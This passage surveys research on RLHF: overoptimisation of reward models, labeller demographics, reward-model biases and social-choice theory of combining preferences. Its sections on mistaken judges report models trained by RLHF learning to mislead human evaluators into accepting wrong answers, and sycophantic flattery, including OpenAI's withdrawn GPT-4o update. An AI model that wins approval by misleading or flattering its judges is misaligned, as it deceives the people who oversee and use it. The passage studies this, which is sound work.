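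Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy can safely move for a given number of comparisons. They use a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the gain in gold score grows roughly as follows:

gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, including when the labels were noisy.

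In their theory, the rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution. If every response suits every prompt, the gain from M comparisons is at most √(2 × log(1 + 2M)) standard deviations. That limit is about 4.2 for 3,000 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by less than a quarter. The allowed divergence, K, should grow with log M, so a hundredfold increase in comparisons justifies adding only about 4.6 to K. Adding less wastes some of the data, and adding more risks overoptimisation.

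The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, whereas a real reward model uses what it learns about one response to score others. The close fit to the experiments suggests that the formula is useful anyway, though both projects measure agreement with another reward model rather than with people. Dropping the reward model does not avoid the problem, since Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in 2024 with direct methods such as DPO.

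### When the judges are mistaken

In these experiments, the gold score was correct by definition. When people are the judges, a policy can also exploit their mistakes, which even a perfectly accurate model of their judgments would reproduce.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct. The tasks were reading-comprehension questions and programming problems whose answers the researchers could check. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but not at doing the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programming problems. The researchers used a standard training procedure and did not try to make the models misleading. People might have caught more errors with more time, but labellers in real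 projects often work quickly too.

Language models can also win approval by agreeing with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy tends to increase with model size. Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants and showed that, in existing comparison data, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira and colleagues analysed how training amplifies such a preference. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review this research.

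The formula for RLHF's best policy shows how much training can amplify labellers' preference for agreement. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses agree with the user, and labellers choose an agreeing response over an otherwise equal one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.1), or 7.4, so the trained policy agrees 88% of the time.

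In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

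OpenAI's standard tests and a small user trial had looked positive, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had changed several things at once, so its account does not show how much of the problem came from the ratings. The trial does show why user approval is a poor test for sycophancy, since people who reward agreement in training data will probably also reward it in a trial.

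### Possible remedies

Collecting new comparisons during training corrects the reward model on the responses the policy now produces, as it did for the endless volleys in *Pong*. Gao and colleagues kept each proxy fixed while they optimised against it, so their curves show what happens without new comparisons. But new comparisons from the same labellers will contain the same mistakes, because a convincing wrong answer that deceived them the first time will probably deceive them again.

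Developers can also train several reward models and distrust responses on which the models disagree. Suppose three models score one response 5, 5 and 1, and another 3, 3 and 3. The first has the higher average, but the second ranks higher if developers use the lowest score. This caution has some theoretical support. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right responses. Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it, because the models often make the same errors. The models all learn from the same labels, so they offer little protection against a mistake that most labellers make.

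A developer can address that weakness more directly by giving labellers more time, access to sources, or tools that run code and point out possible errors. Each comparison then costs more, but the results of Aouad and colleagues suggest that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, so it may be better to spend more on each one. Neither they nor Wen and colleagues tested that trade-off.

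Where a program can check the answer, developers can reward correctness without relying on a judge. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such rewards may make human feedback less central, but expect it to remain important for safety, personalisation and evaluation. Wen and colleagues needed to know the right answers to measure how often people accepted wrong ones, and when the right answers are known, a developer could usually train on correctness instead. For advice, explanations and other work without known right answers, developers cannot do this, and they have no easy way to discover that a model has learned to mislead its judges.

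## Who gives the feedback

A learned reward depends on who judges the responses, and different judges can change it in different ways. Paid labellers compare responses, the developer's staff write the instructions on what labellers should prefer, and users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In some projects, AI models replace the human judges.

A leaning may not carry over from the labellers to the reward model, or from the reward model to the finished chatbot. How much a small difference in reward changes the chatbot depends on the KL penalty, and if the reference policy leans the opposite way from the reward model, the chatbot may still lean the same way as the reference policy after training. A measurement at one stage is therefore only weak evidence about the next.

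### InstructGPT's labellers

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to give feedback for InstructGPT. They found them through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. They kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with people doing the task full-time.

Candidates first took a screening test. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. This favoured people who already judged much as the researchers did. The researchers also scored the candidates' own responses to sensitive prompts. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographic group, so they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

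Nineteen labellers later answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Fourteen were under 35, and 17 had a university degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans made up 17%. About half the team did not answer, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost. Two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so a different person would have given a different answer in roughly a quarter of cases. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that several labels per comparison would have helped them find prompts their labellers disagreed on.

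"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested whether its results were peculiar to its team of labellers. A second group, from the same companies but without the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The general improvement therefore does not seem to depend on the screening. The test reveals little about contested questions, however, because only 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgment.

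### Instructions and prompts

The researchers shaped the reward through their instructions to labellers. While collecting training data, they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same labeller could therefore prefer a response that complied with a harmful request when labelling training data and reject it in the final evaluation.

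InstructGPT usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. It also tended to hedge, sometimes giving several possible answers to a simple question. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what the model knows, a cause that the labellers' backgrounds alone would not reveal.

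The evaluation instructions also explained how to trade one quality against another. Labellers could rate a much more helpful response higher if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The researchers answered further questions in a shared chat room.

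OpenAI's customers also had an influence through the prompts they wrote. For most of the project, OpenAI chose customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. About 96% of the prompts were in English. Labellers had to infer what a customer wanted without seeing how the customer would use the response. A customer's aims could also differ from those of the people using its product. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its website as long as possible.

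Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their method aligned the model with "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" rather than with human values in general, and they do not claim that this group was the right one to ask.

### Users and AI judges

Users know what they meant by a question, so they don't have to guess as much as labellers do. Their ratings can be part of the reward, as they were in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but users who choose to rate responses may differ from those who don't. A click also doesn't show why a user liked or disliked a response.

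OpenAI's account of that update does not describe the users whose ratings the company used, or how much weight those ratings had. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and has said that the document can guide the people who create its training data. It shows what labellers should prefer, but not who they are. The InstructGPT survey does not show who the current labellers are either, because it covers 19 people who worked on a single project several years ago.

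An AI judge may apply its principles in a way that suits some groups better than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) examines finished language models as content moderators. It compares their labels with those of human annotators and calculates what share of each of ten demographic groups was among the annotators whose labels were closest to the model's.

When the researchers built the models' profiles from three of their four datasets, the models were consistently least similar to the 18-to-30, male and sub-Saharan African annotators and most similar to the 30-to-50, female and Oceanian ones. With the fourth, the closest groups varied by model. The same pattern may not hold for comparing chatbot responses, which is a different task from moderating content. If it did, a developer who relied on a single AI judge would get the same leaning in every comparison, whereas a mixed team of people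 would at least disagree.

### What a wider group of people prefers

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected feedback from a much broader group than InstructGPT's labellers. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. The sample included at least 300 people each from the UK and the US, chosen to match the census by age, sex and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies so that countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate.

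Participants first described themselves and rated how important various qualities are in a chatbot. They then held up to six conversations each, some on any subject they liked, some about their values and some about controversial issues. Up to four language models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike OpenAI's labellers, they received no guidelines about what makes a good answer. In total, they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

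Most participants agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed far more about the importance of a model's alignment with values, which they rated 54 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides. A narrow group of labellers may therefore judge fluency adequately but be a poor guide to how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

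After each conversation, participants also rated their reasons for preferring the best answer, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the priorities they had given in the survey. Kirk and colleagues note that the task design or the particular conversations may explain this. Still, the weak correlation suggests that asking people for principles and asking them to compare responses could produce different rewards, even from the same people.

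Different groups also tended to raise different topics, although people from many backgrounds contributed to every topic. Changing who takes part can therefore change the questions as well as the judgements. PRISM included only English speakers, and its sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

### The leanings of reward models

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested which groups' opinions seven publicly available reward models match. One set of 493 questions came from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages using the same exponential formula as the Bradley-Terry model. Elle compared these percentages with each group's actual answers and measured the match on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (perfect match).

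How closely a reward model matched people depended mainly on the model. On questions from PRISM, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the models tended to rank demographic groups in a similar order. On the American surveys, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and people with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high.

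These figures partly reflect how the scores are converted to percentages. Scores of 1 and 0 for two answers become 73% and 27%, while scores of 3 and 0 become 95% and 5%, though both pairs rank the answers the same way. A reward model that gives all answers similar scores therefore produces nearly equal percentages, which are closest to those of groups whose members are evenly divided. Some groups may match well because their members disagree, even if the model doesn't favour their views.

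Elle also tried three ways of telling the reward model whose views to represent: describing a member of the group, asking the model to answer as one, and adding a survey question the person had already answered. None reliably improved the match, and most models matched the groups better without them. For the reward models tested, mostly in 2024, a developer could not correct a narrow set of labels just by naming a different group in the prompt.

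The models showed less consistent leanings in tests of stereotypes. One test describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. If the text contains no further evidence, the right answer is "unknown". One reward model never scored that answer highest, while another did so very often, even when the text identified the culprit.

Elle argues that reward models with the same rankings would produce the same trained model. With a KL penalty, however, the size of each difference in score also matters. Elle did not train any language models on these rewards, so the results show leanings only in the reward models. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, cites earlier research that found a different leaning in finished models, whose opinions were closer to those of liberal, educated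 and Western people.

### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model's leanings may come from the pretrained language model it was built on rather than from labellers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each reward model scored a large number of possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

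Earlier work by Christian had found that a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, even though the same developer had trained both on the same human comparisons. The 2026 study used 54 versions of such questions and a standard list of words related either to agency, such as "success" and "skills", or to communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the questions asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standards.

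Christian and colleagues traced the pattern to the language models themselves. As in DPO, they treated the difference between two models' log-probabilities as an implicit reward. Very rare words can produce huge differences that never affect what a model writes, so the researchers multiplied each difference by the average of the two probabilities. A word with a probability of 0.1 under Gemma and 0.5 under Llama gets a score of 0.3 × log 5, or 0.48. If the probabilities are 0.00001 and 0.00005, the score is only about 0.00005.

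By this measure, the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model gives its highest score to "Freedom" and one of its lowest to "Love". The researchers repeated the comparison with larger versions, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings. The gap generally grew with model size. Similar differences in word rankings existed before either company trained its model to follow instructions.

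The researchers also trained their own reward models on both Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for each. They report that the effect reappeared and was surprisingly durable when they varied the source and amount of data. One likely reason is that comparisons correct a reward model only on the kinds of differences they contain. When labellers compare recipes or emails, their choices do little to change how the model scores freedom and love.

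One-word answers to grand questions are far from ordinary chatbot use, and a slight preference for "Love" may have no visible effect on a reply about tax forms. Still, the results suggest that a reward model is not a neutral record of its labellers' choices. Even with a perfectly representative group of labellers, a developer could get different values by starting from a different language model.

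### How the labeller pool changes a finished model

Researchers need to train otherwise identical models on different people's judgments to find out whether labellers' backgrounds affect the finished model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five responses to gender-related prompts for qualities including toxicity and emotional awareness. The responses came from a language model without safety filters, so many were likely to be objectionable.

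Demographic groups judged the same responses differently. The researchers estimated that men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. But members of the same group often disagreed too. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

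The researchers then compared two groups at a time, using DPO to train a separate model on an equal number of ratings from each group. They repeated each comparison with seven language models, and GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses. The table shows the average differences, which are equivalent to about 3 to 5 percentage points.

| Groups whose ratings trained the models | Quality measured | First group's model minus second group's |
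|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The make-up of the labeller pool affected the finished models only slightly. In one experiment, training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training. The difference between using women's and men's ratings was about a seventh of that. The method of handling disagreement between raters also had a larger effect than the raters' demographics.

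The choice of evaluator may have affected the results for emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but Ali and colleagues do not report whether it agreed equally with each group of participants. If its judgements of emotional awareness are closer to those of liberal participants, it would favour the model trained on their ratings. A fairer test would have people from both groups judge both models. The experiment also covers only gender-related prompts, and because DPO uses no separate reward model, it does not show what a reward model would have kept or lost.

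### Attempts to ask the public

Some developers have asked the public to help write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative of the population, voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The organisers kept statements that had enough support across different groups of voters, combined similar ideas, and reworded them as principles that an AI judge could apply.

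About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written for its own model. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Anthropic then trained one model on each set of principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. Their political leanings were also similar.

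This is unusually direct evidence, because the exercise followed public input through to a finished model. But the organisers still chose the country, set the rules for keeping a statement and wrote the final wording. An AI judge then interpreted the principles, and its leanings may help explain why the two models' politics were so similar.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their rankings with what its Model Spec would recommend. The company reported that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, it changed some passages and declined or postponed other changes. Ranking answers avoids asking people for abstract principles, which may differ from what they prefer in practice. But OpenAI still decided which disagreements justified a change, and a revised document does not by itself show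 that the company's models behave differently.

How people are asked matters as well as who is asked. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a diverse group of labellers is not enough if each prompt can have only one winning response. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Three participants saw each prompt and could accept any number of its three responses. For 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority.

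That figure is less striking than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses that a majority accepted. The participants' written explanations are better evidence that several answers can be valid, because some participants defended a losing response on coherent cultural or practical grounds. A forced choice between two responses would not have recorded that both were acceptable.

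### Who should decide

Experts have a strong claim to give the feedback where an answer can be wrong. A doctor can spot a dangerous dose that an ordinary labeller would miss, and in experiments by Wen and colleagues, people without enough time or knowledge accepted many wrong answers. But medical training does not settle how bluntly a chatbot should discuss a poor prognosis, and experts may share a narrow outlook. Ali and colleagues cite an argument by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson that the people who shape AI safety are too similar to one another to have legitimacy or a broad enough view. They conclude that expertise should support public participation, not replace it.

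Gârbacea would give individual users much more influence. One person wants a technical idea explained with equations and another wants an analogy, and neither is mistaken. A single reward for everyone may suit an average user who does not exist. Gârbacea cites tests in which personalised models did 15% to 30% better than models that treated everyone alike.

Gârbacea accepts that a model that learns what each user likes may also learn to flatter or manipulate them. The proposed answer is to personalise only within safety limits that apply to everyone, but someone still has to set those limits. Responses also affect people other than the user. For example, a landlord who asks a chatbot for a threatening letter to a tenant may be pleased with a response that harms the tenant.

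The tenant's position is a good reason to consult people who are affected by a system but do not use it. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text would mainly affect a minority group, labellers from that group might deserve more weight. In practice, a developer can consult only a small sample of the people affected, and they answer questions the developer has chosen. Ouyang and colleagues also doubt that any process could align a system with everyone's preferences or produce trade-offs that everyone would accept.

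Somebody has to turn conflicting demands into usable instructions, and the developer could keep the final decision and answer for the results. A company can correct a mistake quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, and courts and regulators can hold a company responsible more easily than an anonymous crowd of raters. But a company also has a commercial interest in the outcome, and outsiders can hold it to account only if they know what it chose. They can connect InstructGPT's hedging with an instruction to labellers because its developers described that instruction, but they can't trace a model's behaviour to its reward in this way if the judges and weights remain secret.

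These claims conflict less than they appear to, because each is strongest for a different kind of question. PRISM's participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, which leaves experts to check whether they are. Users can choose the style of a reply without much effect on anyone else. The case for wider consultation, and for full disclosure by the developer, is strongest when values differ and the answer affects people outside the conversation.

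## How conflicting judgments are combined

Labellers often disagree because they want different things, and fitting a single reward to their judgments requires a rule for resolving the disagreements. Developers rarely choose this rule, because training supplies one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit rules for combining preferences. Researchers can use social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, to identify the rule that RLHF uses and compare it with others.

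### The voting rule in reward modelling

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by the average share of its pairwise contests that it wins. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from one set of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

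Suppose 51% of labellers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other 49% rank them B, C, A. The table compares their choices with the predictions of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward.

| Contest | Labellers who prefer the first response | Prediction of the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 33% |
| A against C | 51% | 69% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other options. But the fitted reward ranks B first because B has the highest average win share, at 0.745, compared with 0.51 for A and 0.245 for C. The fitted scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

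The reward gets every contest wrong and still has the lowest possible loss. Halpern and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when each response's average predicted win share equals its actual average. The predictions for A are 33% and 69%, which average to its actual 51%. A response with a higher score also has a higher predicted share against every opponent, so the scores must rank responses by their average win share.

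Training the policy then widens the gap. If the reference policy produces all three responses equally often and the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces B about 1,200 times as often as A.

People who believe in majority rule would call the choice of B a fault, since A beats each of the others in a direct vote. Others would call it a sensible compromise, because B is everyone's first or second choice and 49% of labellers rank A last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broad acceptance over the support of a narrow majority. Critics have long complained that it therefore favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

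The result also depends on which responses the labellers compare. Nobody ranks C first, but without C, A would beat B by 51 to 49. A would still come first if A and B were equally common and C made up less than about 2% of the responses. The developer generates the responses, so it can change which one wins even if every labeller's opinion stays the same.

Language models make this problem worse because they often write the same answer in several ways. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 75% prefer Y to Z. X's average share across its two comparisons is 60%, and Y's is 57.5%. If the model writes Z twice in slightly different words, Y's 75% share against Z counts twice. Y's average rises to 63.3% while X's stays at 60%, so Y now ranks above X.

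In 2025, Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. The two versions of Z would each count for half, and X would stay ahead. Someone still has to decide how to measure resemblance, and the proof assumes that people's preferences change only gradually as the wording changes.

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and train only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the first example, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. Keeping only the majority's choice changes the winner here, though a developer might think of it as removing noise from the data.

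### What carries over from Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. It proves that no rule can handle every possible combination of rankings and also meet these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
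- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

A reward function ranks responses, so Arrow's theorem applies to any method that turns complete rankings of a fixed set of responses into a reward function. The Borda count satisfies unanimity and has no dictator, but how it orders responses A and B can depend on where people rank a third response, C.

Giving up that condition is reasonable. In the example, labellers who prefer B to A rank C between them, while those who prefer A to B rank the two next to each other. This suggests that the first group may have the stronger preference, and Borda takes that into account. The evidence is rough, because the number of responses ranked between A and B depends on what the language model happened to write.

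Other parts of the theorem fit RLHF less well. Gârbacea notes that Arrow's conditions concern rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF optimises a continuous reward with a probabilistic model. How often people make mistakes can also reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another, which a ranking cannot. A policy can divide its probability among several responses instead of choosing one winner. Because the theorem covers every possible combination of rankings, it does not imply that there will be a problem when labellers mostly agree. Gârbacea argues that the central insight still holds because no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values.

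### Rewards that overrule everyone

In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues argued in a position paper that social choice should guide how developers handle diverse feedback. The same year, Luise Ge and colleagues tested reward learning against axioms, the formal conditions that voting theorists expect a good voting rule to meet. They proved that a fitted reward can rank one response above another even when every labeller prefers the second. Halpern and colleagues note that every standard voting rule avoids this.

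The failure occurs because a real reward model cannot score each response independently. Ge and colleagues studied rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, so changing a weight to fit one comparison affects many others. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how fitting the weights can go wrong even with one labeller and a limit on their overall size.

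Suppose the labeller values the first of two features at 0.5 and the second at 1. Three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), so they are worth 0.5, 0 and 0.005 to the labeller. The labeller therefore prefers the third response to the second. Training puts almost all the available weight on the first feature, because that best separates the first response from the other two. The third response then scores about −0.01 and falls below the second.

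Disagreement among labellers can keep the weights small even without an explicit limit. When labellers disagree about a pair, a large difference in score produces a high loss whichever response it favours.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its size. Their polynomial counterexample needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

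They restore unanimity for weighted sums by assuming ideal data, in which the differences between compared responses are all the same length and point in every direction of the feature space equally often. Even with such data, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Ge and colleagues had earlier restored unanimity by replacing the training loss with a rule adapted from voting theory.

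These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often they do in the much larger networks that developers use. Large groups of labellers are also seldom unanimous, as Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge. They apply the axiom mainly to short lists of written principles and treat each principle as a voter. In that setting, a failure could give the higher reward to the less helpful and more toxic of two responses.

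### Conflicts that no set of scores can express

Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each person's ranking is consistent. No reward function can reproduce such a cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One arises because the model's representation of text omits some differences between responses, and the other because no set of scores could express certain conflicts between judgments. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second by revealing more cycles in the judgments.

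Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by two to one. A model that cannot distinguish the first response from the third has to give them the same score, and Dong and colleagues count its error as lost information. A richer model can distinguish all three, but it still fits best when it scores them equally, because each wins half its contests on average. Its error is the same size, but now counts as conflict.

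Experiments used synthetic data and people's preferences among jokes, types of sushi and chatbot responses. As the representation became richer, the loss of information fell and the loss from conflict rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, both for reward models and for DPO.

The increase in total error beyond that size probably reflects how the researchers fitted or measured the rewards. A representation that only adds distinctions lets the model keep its earlier scores, so its best possible fit cannot get worse. It is more certain that a better representation cannot remove error caused by a real conflict.

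This matters more if cycles are common. Dong and colleagues cite a theoretical result that cycles become almost certain as the number of labellers grows, but even a large group would produce few cycles if its members agreed about most responses.

### How much people can lose

The axioms do not measure how much people lose from a bad collective choice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), by Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang, calculates the worst-case loss. It assumes that each response has a value between 0 and 1 for each person and that the aim is the highest average value.

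Comparisons are a poor guide to this average because they contain little information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose the chance that someone chooses the first of two responses is σ(20 × the difference in value), so a difference of 0.1 gives 88%. If 90% of people value the first response 0.1 more and 10% value the second 1 more, the first wins 79% of comparisons, but the second has a slightly higher average value. If everyone instead valued the first 0.067 more, it would also win 79% of comparisons, so the win rate alone doesn't show which response has the higher average value.

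Distortion is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value the policy delivers, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report bounds on distortion that depend on η, which was 20 in the example. When η is large and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. RLHF without a KL penalty has a worst-case distortion of at least about η and at most a multiple of η². When η is 20, the two lower bounds are roughly 10 and 20.

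The worst case gets worse as people become more reliable, because their mistakes reveal how strong their preferences are. These figures apply to the most unfavourable populations, so they are not estimates for a typical prompt.

Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing views, but that two are enough under some structural assumptions. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

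### A reward with a spread

A developer can give each response a mean reward and a spread instead of a single score. A response that everyone finds fairly good and one that people love or hate may have the same mean, but the second has a larger spread. A cautious developer could subtract the spread from the mean. A response with a mean of 1 and a spread of 1 would then score 0, while one with a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2 would score 0.6.

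Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* why comparisons alone cannot determine both the mean and the spread. Their model predicts that 92% of people prefer the first response whether the two responses have means of 2 and 1 with spreads of 0.5, or means of 4 and 2 with spreads of 1.

One solution adds two labels, which record whether a response's quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. If the quality has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold of 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding a threshold of 1, its mean must be 1 and its spread about 1.

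The reward models were built on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained on four datasets. With the 3-billion-parameter model and one of these datasets, the new method reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model and 73.2% for a model with a spread but no thresholds. On a second test, PPE-P, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

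The comparison gives the new method an advantage because it used threshold labels from other AI models, and the ordinary reward models did not. Some of the gain may come from what the AI models that supplied the labels know about quality, rather than from a better account of disagreement. Fang and colleagues also used the rewards to train a 1-billion-parameter policy. The new method gave stable results, but a larger reward model, rather than people, judged them.

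This approach works best when a developer wants to avoid divisive responses. It requires extra labels, and the spread does not show which people dislike a response.

### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, learns separate rewards for groups with different preferences. It then trains one policy to maximize the expected reward of whichever group has the lowest. It is most useful when a single reward would serve a minority very badly and the other groups would lose only a little reward if this were fixed.

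MaxMin can greatly lower the average reward to help a small minority. Suppose response X has a reward of 0.9 for 95% of people and 0.2 for the rest, while response Y has a reward of 0.4 for everyone. MaxMin chooses Y, which doubles the minority's reward but lowers the average from 0.865 to 0.4. Deciding which group is worst off requires a further assumption, because comparisons do not determine the zero point of each group's reward.

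Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a rule less drastic than MaxMin that maximises average benefit while ensuring that nobody falls below a set floor. They show that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. MaxMin is the special case in which the floor is as high as possible.

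Researchers have applied rules for combining conflicting preferences to kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving-car dilemmas and chatbot responses. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. Under both ordinary RLHF and the rule that maximises average benefit, some of these people did worse than if the model had chosen between responses at random. Setting a minimum benefit for each person prevented this but lowered the average, and a few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of that drop.

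Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these outcomes from preferences fitted to 15 features of the responses, without training a language model. To set a floor for each individual, the developer must also know who gave each label, which ordinary RLHF data need not record.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces scores with a model that predicts which of any two responses people would prefer. Training looks for a policy that no other policy can beat on average. The policy improves by competing against versions of itself, and a KL penalty keeps it near the reference policy.

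When the set of responses is fixed and there is no penalty, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Germain Kreweras proposed and Peter Fishburn developed. It assigns probabilities to the responses so that a response drawn at random with those probabilities wins at least half the time against any alternative.

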